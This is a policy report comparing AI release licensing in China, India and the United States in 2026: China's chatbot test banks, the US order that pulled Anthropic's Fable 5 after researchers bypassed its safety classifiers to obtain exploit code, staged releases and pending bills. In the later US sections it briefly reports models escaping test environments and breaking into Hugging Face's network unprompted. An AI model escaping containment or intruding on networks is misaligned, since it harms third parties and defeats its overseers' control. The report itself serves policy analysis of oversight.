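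The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

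Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use the source. The company checks again after collection and filters everything that remains. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96 percent of those items must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass.

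The company also writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out a bad answer. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, and the company must update it every month. Human reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks its answers to another random selection of at least 1,000. In both tests, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks before any filtering.

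A model could pass that test by refusing to answer anything, so the standard requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse every question in one bank and answer every question in the other. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, which a cautious company might prefer its model to avoid. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. If they draw 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

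A serious weakness is that the pass marks apply to all the risks together. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 about trade secrets. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that got all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point. A model that failed every question about overthrowing the state would lose only about 2.5 points. Chinese officials would surely notice that failure. But if a regulator tested for help with biological weapons in the same way, it could approve a model that gave such help every time it was asked.

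### Numbers, delays and penalties

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total at the end of June was 988, according to 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so the CAC accepted an average of more than 60 a month between those dates.

Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler procedure by the end of October. If a company builds its product on a model that already has a filing, it registers with the local branch of the CAC instead of going through the full procedure. It must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, so unapproved services are fairly easy to spot.

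The *Interim Measures* give the CAC no deadline for accepting a filing. The first chatbots, including Baidu's, opened to the general public about two weeks after the measures took effect, but later applicants often waited months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The model passed on the second attempt, after the company talked to other companies and guessed what to change.

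Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, in the United States in October 2024. IT之家's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) lists it among seven on-phone services whose filings the Chinese authorities announced in July 2026. The regulator probably did not cause the whole delay, because Apple also had to find a Chinese partner.

Nobody outside the government knows how often the CAC refuses a filing, since its notices list only the successful ones. China therefore has no public figure comparable to the FDA's first-round approval rate for new drugs, and a company that gives up after two attempts does not appear in any public record.

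Penalties are easier to find. Under Article 21, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. In 2024, officials in a district of Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced prohibited content, and made the operator switch off the writing function for 15 days. In 2025, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products during a national campaign that targeted, among other things, services without a filing or registration.

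### From content to catastrophic risk

The Chinese system mainly controls the content that models produce for the public. None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials could stretch "national security" or "terrorism" to cover instructions for an attack, but the tests are lists of questions, which cannot show whether a model can break into a computer network. Because internal use is exempt, a developer could also run the most capable model in China inside its own offices without any test.

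The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The practical work has been more modest. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

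A national AI law could go further. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports that the cabinet's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on a comprehensive law. On the same day in May, the legislature published its own plan, which listed the law only as a project to research and draft, with a debate if circumstances allowed. On 3 November an official of the national planning agency again promised to speed up the law, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

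Standards for the whole life cycle could reach training and internal deployment, which the present approval system does not cover. These standards would not be a licence, though, and the official did not announce one for training. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) is right in the sense that the CAC already has an approval procedure and years of practice using it. But to stop a model that is good at hacking, such as Anthropic's Mythos, the CAC would need different tests and people who could run them. It would also need power over the publication of weights, which the measures do not mention.

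The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those models had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have run other tests privately, and would have needed some for their filings, but outsiders cannot check those results.

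Some firms have recently become more careful. MiniMax found that its new model, M4, could break modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and attack the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax held back some of these abilities from the public version and will offer them only to certain Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek has also published stricter rules for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for a state newspaper that presents these steps as responsible corporate behaviour, and they may well be. But the national test does not cover the dangers MiniMax was looking for, and a competitor could lawfully have chosen not to look for them.

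The courts may add some pressure after the fact. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of AI software liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

### Open-weight models and the innovation argument

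Supporters of licensing can point out that China requires approval and still has some of the world's best open-weight models. Chinese models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide by July 2026, according to planning agency figures reported by 钛媒体, and American companies are among the users. Releases have continued, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, even though observers have expected a crackdown on open weights since DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

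China's experience is good evidence that requiring approval before release need not cripple an AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about licensing frontier models, because China requires no approval for the most important stages. Developers can train, experiment and use their models internally without waiting for the CAC, so a slow approval delays only the public service in China, whereas a training licence would delay the research itself.

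The CAC also accepts hundreds of filings. Companies can usually fix a politically awkward answer with more training or a filter, then apply again. A regulator worried about biological weapons might have to refuse a model because of the knowledge it contains, and the developer might have no quick way to fix it. China's experience is weak evidence of how investors would react to such refusals.

No one knows what Chinese companies would have built without the rules. Peltzman had data on American drugs from before 1962 and a comparison with Britain, but Chinese chatbots had hardly reached the market when the measures arrived. Government money, a large supply of engineers and American limits on chip sales all affected the industry at the same time. Some founders may have dropped an idea because they did not want to be responsible for a chatbot's politics, and they would not appear in any statistics.

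China may become stricter about open weights. Webster notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his July speech but also called for "security and controllability", and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reports warnings from policy analysts that regulation may soon change as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 catch up with the frontier. Officials have also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such limits would partly be meant to keep Chinese technology from competitors, so they would not necessarily make the models safer for people in China.

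### India's advisory of March 2024

India briefly tried to introduce a release licence without passing a law. In February 2024, weeks before a general election, Google's Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, accused Google of breaking India's internet rules.

On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent internet platforms an advisory telling them to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label the output as possibly unreliable and report to the ministry within 15 days. The advisory did not explain how to apply, what evidence to send or how long a decision would take. It also did not define "unreliable". Every large language model makes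 mistakes, so a strict official could have demanded an application for all of them.

Entrepreneurs and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". On 4 March Chandrasekhar said the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups, which the advisory had not made clear. Lawyers doubted that it was binding, because the ministry had relied on platforms' general duties under existing internet rules.

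On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement. No company had time to go through the process, so the episode provides no evidence of how an Indian licence would have affected safety or innovation. When the ministry first required permission, it had neither a test nor anyone to run one. China's regulators also softened their rules after criticism, but they had published a draft for comment in April 2023, four months before companies had to comply.

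## US control of frontier model releases in 2026

India's ministry dropped its demand for permission after two weeks. The United States had no AI licensing law in 2026 either, but by the end of June its government had forced one company's best models off the market and persuaded another to hold back its own.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

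Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests concern only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not count.

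The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for releasing models in stages. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, such as banks and utilities. The public would get the model after the partners do, but the order sets no limit on how long that gap can last.

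Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials cannot use section 3 to create a licence, but they can still use other laws, and a later clause preserves the powers that Congress has already given to agencies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme misses any developer that declines to join. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave developers a stronger reason to join.

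### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety depended on its safeguards, which include classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking).

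Researchers at Amazon found a way around them, getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

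In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the directive but disagreed with it. It had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. It thought perfect safeguards were probably impossible at present, so a rule allowing a recall over any narrow bypass would stop almost every new frontier model. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

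Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its small, older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but Lutnick's letter gave no specific evidence to the contrary. If the tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Officials could still reasonably worry that a better bypass would unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, since the underlying model was the same.

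On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had decided there were appropriate safeguards against "diversion risks". Mythos 5 therefore came back before the other model, which had more safeguards. This order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, because officials could check a list of organisations but not millions of members of the public.

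The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers staff, computing power, and earlier access to future models and their safeguards. No published rule required any of this, so another developer in the same position could not tell how much it would have to offer.

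### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export rules, which require licences for certain goods, software and technology. BIS can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, even if the public rules do not require one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from exporting certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

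Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters usually concern specific foreign buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and often come before a public rule. An order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the model runs in a data centre and she receives only its answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely in this way was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that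 power now.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access to Fable 5 could transfer some of the technology. A foreign company could put millions of questions to the model and use the answers to train its own, a method called distillation. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States as releasing the code. The comparison favours Anthropic, although distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code.

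Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia. That rule is a poor basis for an order that also applied to Canadians, though hacking tools are an obvious concern in the listed countries. The letter also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Lutnick had followed the consultation process that the law requires for identifying such technologies. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the order withdrawn, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

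On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have no reason to decide the main question.

Even if the order was lawful, an export licence is badly suited to preventing misuse. A developer able to verify citizenship could have kept selling Fable 5 to any US citizen, including criminals. Export law is also weak against open-weight models, because the rules generally exempt software that a company has published for anyone to use. It therefore works best on models that run on the developer's own computers, which are already the easiest to switch off.

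### The government's other powers

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed the laws the president could use without new legislation. It concluded that a complete licensing system would require a new statute, but that several older laws could provide parts of such a system.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report on large training runs, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office. In theory the act also lets the president allocate scarce materials, so he could reserve advanced chips for developers that met safety conditions. No president has used this power since the Cold War. Congress renewed the act in 2019 for six years, so a permanent system based on it could lapse unless Congress kept renewing it.

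During a declared emergency, the president can also restrict dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Government contracts could require safety tests, but a developer could avoid the tests by giving up the contracts. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a reckless release as an unfair business practice, though it normally deals with consumer fraud and would need a separate case against each company.

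Any ban on publishing weights would also raise a free speech question. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Courts have not settled the question for weights, but LawAI thinks the government may have a stronger case there, because people cannot read weights and their only use is to run a model.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the request said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. TechSpot's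 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration also thought a slow release would let intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model.

OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), it said that a small group of trusted partners would get the model first and that it had told the government who they were. It judged that GPT‑5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. It also argued against making the arrangement "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems.

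OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it was negotiating two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's models. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. He also said that BIS had not needed to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments before sending the Anthropic letter, though it would have needed to for an ordinary licence application.

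Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI makes this less likely, since officials were clearly worried about more than one company's models. But officials sent Anthropic an order with threats of prosecution after its launch, rather than a request beforehand as they did with OpenAI.

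The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that officials had approved anything, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases belonged entirely to the companies.

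This was legally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have launched the model without breaking any rule on AI releases. It does not fairly describe what had happened to Anthropic, which could have been prosecuted for giving Fable 5 to a foreigner without a licence. Lutnick himself had used the word that the White House rejected. When Fable 5 returned, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

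### Gold Eagle

Trump's June order had called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the government opened it, under the name Gold Eagle, a week after the GPT-5.6 launch. Frontier models can find flaws faster than companies can fix them, so somebody has to check the reports, avoid duplicated work and decide which repairs are most urgent. The White House (2026) described only these tasks for Gold Eagle and did not mention choosing who could use a new model.

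*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported a second purpose for Gold Eagle. Anthropic and OpenAI had until then chosen the early users of their most powerful models. An anonymous source said Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies got access. The White House again replied that such decisions were up to the developers.

The claim about Gold Eagle's role is weakly supported, but the general idea is plausible. Trump's order invites developers to choose their trusted partners with the government, and officials had already approved a list of users for Mythos 5. Choosing the users is a considerable power even if the government never refuses a release. A bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can fix flaws in its own systems first. A bank left off the list has to wait, and there are no published rules on how to apply.

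### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies in Washington. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

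Under the June order, the framework should set out how officials get access to a model before release and how they protect the developer's secrets. But people outside the process do not know which models it covers, what happens if the government finds a problem, or whether allies such as Britain can be trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

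The government has good reason to keep the exact hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help a developer train its model to pass them and could show attackers what the government fears most. But this does not justify hiding the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or how a company can challenge their decisions. China publishes the number of questions in its chatbot test and the pass mark.

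In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, which gives an advantage to the large companies that saw it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

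### From Congress's complaints to the September accord

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on the day of the August meeting. They accepted that officials might have been responding to real dangers, but argued that making decisions case by case and in private could also do harm. They warned that customers might move to Chinese models if access to American ones became unpredictable (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked what standards the administration used and which laws it relied on. One of the five, Adam Schiff, later proposed the MONITOR Act, which would put an approval requirement into law.

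The senators also described an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and, without being told to, broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. The OpenAI break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a check at release would have come too late. Under the June order, the government might see a model only in the last weeks before its partners do, after the developer has been running it for months.

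On 29 September companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November in *What's In A Name?*. The accord led to more definite promises than the June order had. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

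The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard. They may still be useful, because they could examine how a company handles a model before release, which is when the July break-in happened. But a company that ignored an unfavorable audit would break a voluntary promise, not a licensing law. If the government wanted to stop the company's next model, it would probably have to ask, as it did with OpenAI, or send another letter like the one Anthropic received.

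## Licensing bills in the US Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace the government's letters and requests to AI companies with a law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the earliest of these proposals, a short outline for an AI law, in September 2023, four months after Altman's first testimony. Under their outline, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit it. The outline did not specify how dangerous a model had to be before the body could refuse a licence.

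In April 2024 four other senators published a framework that dealt only with extreme risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, lists these as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Under the framework's tiered release licences, a low-risk model might get permission for open release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers.

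On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over whatever the department asked for, including the models' weights. A developer that released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

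The 2025 bill, which has not become law, would require developers to take part in the tests, but not to pass them. If a model gave the testers a working recipe for nerve gas, the developer could still release the model without breaking this law. That makes the bill a disclosure rule by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because nobody can veto a release. The department would have to use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress within about a year.

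### The bills of 2026

Congressional interest grew after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In June, House members circulated a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

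On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's main rules on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. They turned the draft into a bill in only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's four cosponsors, then pushed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, he wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

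Senators were also negotiating a bill. Their September draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of safety, consumer and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

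*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which leaked in October.

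### A licence and a power to block

Only the MONITOR Act would create a true licence, requiring a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the other bills, a developer could release its model unless the government blocked it.

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 March. Evaluators find that Heron nearly always refuses to help with biological weapons, but one evaluator gets part of a useful answer after weeks of trying. Nobody knows whether an attacker could get the rest.

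If Heron needs a licence, the company applies and waits. On 1 March the authority still has doubts, so Heron stays off the market while the company runs more tests or adds safeguards. If the authority refuses the licence, the company can appeal but normally has to keep Heron off the market until it wins.

If the government only has the power to block a model, the company can release Heron on 1 March. Officials have the same doubts, but now they need grounds to order the company to stop. They may still be arguing about the evidence in April, when millions of people are using the model. If the company has published Heron's weights, an order in April will achieve almost nothing.

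Both systems would probably allow Heron if it were plainly safe, and stop it if it had written out a complete recipe. The difference matters when the evidence is unclear, which will be common while evaluations are as limited as they are now. If staff are short, a licensing authority delays safe models, while one that can only block models lets dangerous ones through.

The 1938 US drug law set a waiting period during which the FDA could block a new drug from sale. The 1962 amendments replaced this with a true licence, so companies needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. A waiting period would make a power to block AI models much more useful, because officials would see each model before customers did.

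| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | Leaked in October; company promised revisions |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Evaluators who certify themselves |
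| What keeps a model off the market | Lack of approval | An order from the commerce secretary | A government order | A federal court order |
| Who has to act first | The developer | The government | The government | The government, by going to court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Many frontier AI laws overridden |

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In a September essay in his newsletter, *The Schiff Notes*, he had argued that Congress should require "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited Congress's failure to regulate social media as a reason not to let AI companies police themselves.

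Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's licence as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Conner likewise calls the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system. The main advantage of a statute is that it can specify what an applicant must prove, how long the authority has to answer and where the applicant can appeal. Officials settled these points privately with Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

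Under the MONITOR Act, the authority would rely on independent organisations to test models, much as the FDA relies on companies' clinical trials. It would need inspectors like the FDA's to check those tests, because otherwise it could officially approve a poorly tested model. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

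The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, would license the organisations that evaluate AI models, which it calls independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests it would use. The Commerce Department must find every part of the plan adequate.

The department must revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks. The evaluator can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer ignored it. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems in writing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, said in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that "a competitive market of independent verifiers"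 will work. Competition could improve the tests, but an evaluator that finds fewer problems might also attract more customers, so the threat of losing its licence would have to outweigh that incentive.

Like the 2025 bill, the July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning too. It puts heavier duties on bigger developers. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. For a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, a licensed evaluator also assesses whether its precautions are good enough.

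To count as large or very large, a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would therefore be neither, even if it had the most capable model in the world. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that some important models might never go on general sale.

The compute threshold has a similar flaw. The Commerce Department must review it at least every two years and consider how much more efficient algorithms have become, but it may only raise the threshold. If developers learn to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, the department cannot lower it to include them. Altman told senators in 2023 that a compute threshold would have to change for this reason.

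The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Information already available elsewhere does not count.

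The precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably say whether the chance is 1 percent or 10 percent, and each evaluator would use its own methods to estimate it. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it still has no binding federal safety standards.

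The July bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as California's transparency law SB 53, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

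This is stricter than an ordinary power to block, because the company must meet the standards even if the secretary never issues an order. It also covers internal deployment, which a release licence does not. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. The sponsors promise developers due process and say the emergency power is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against others, so Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI.

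The most unusual part of the bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing their models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Many researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems faster than people can check them.

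Suppose CAISI allows the length of the programming tasks a company's models can finish to double at most once every six months. The company's best model can finish tasks that would take a skilled person 20 hours. Three months later, a new model can finish 80-hour tasks. The company has broken the limit, but it may not find out until it has trained the model.

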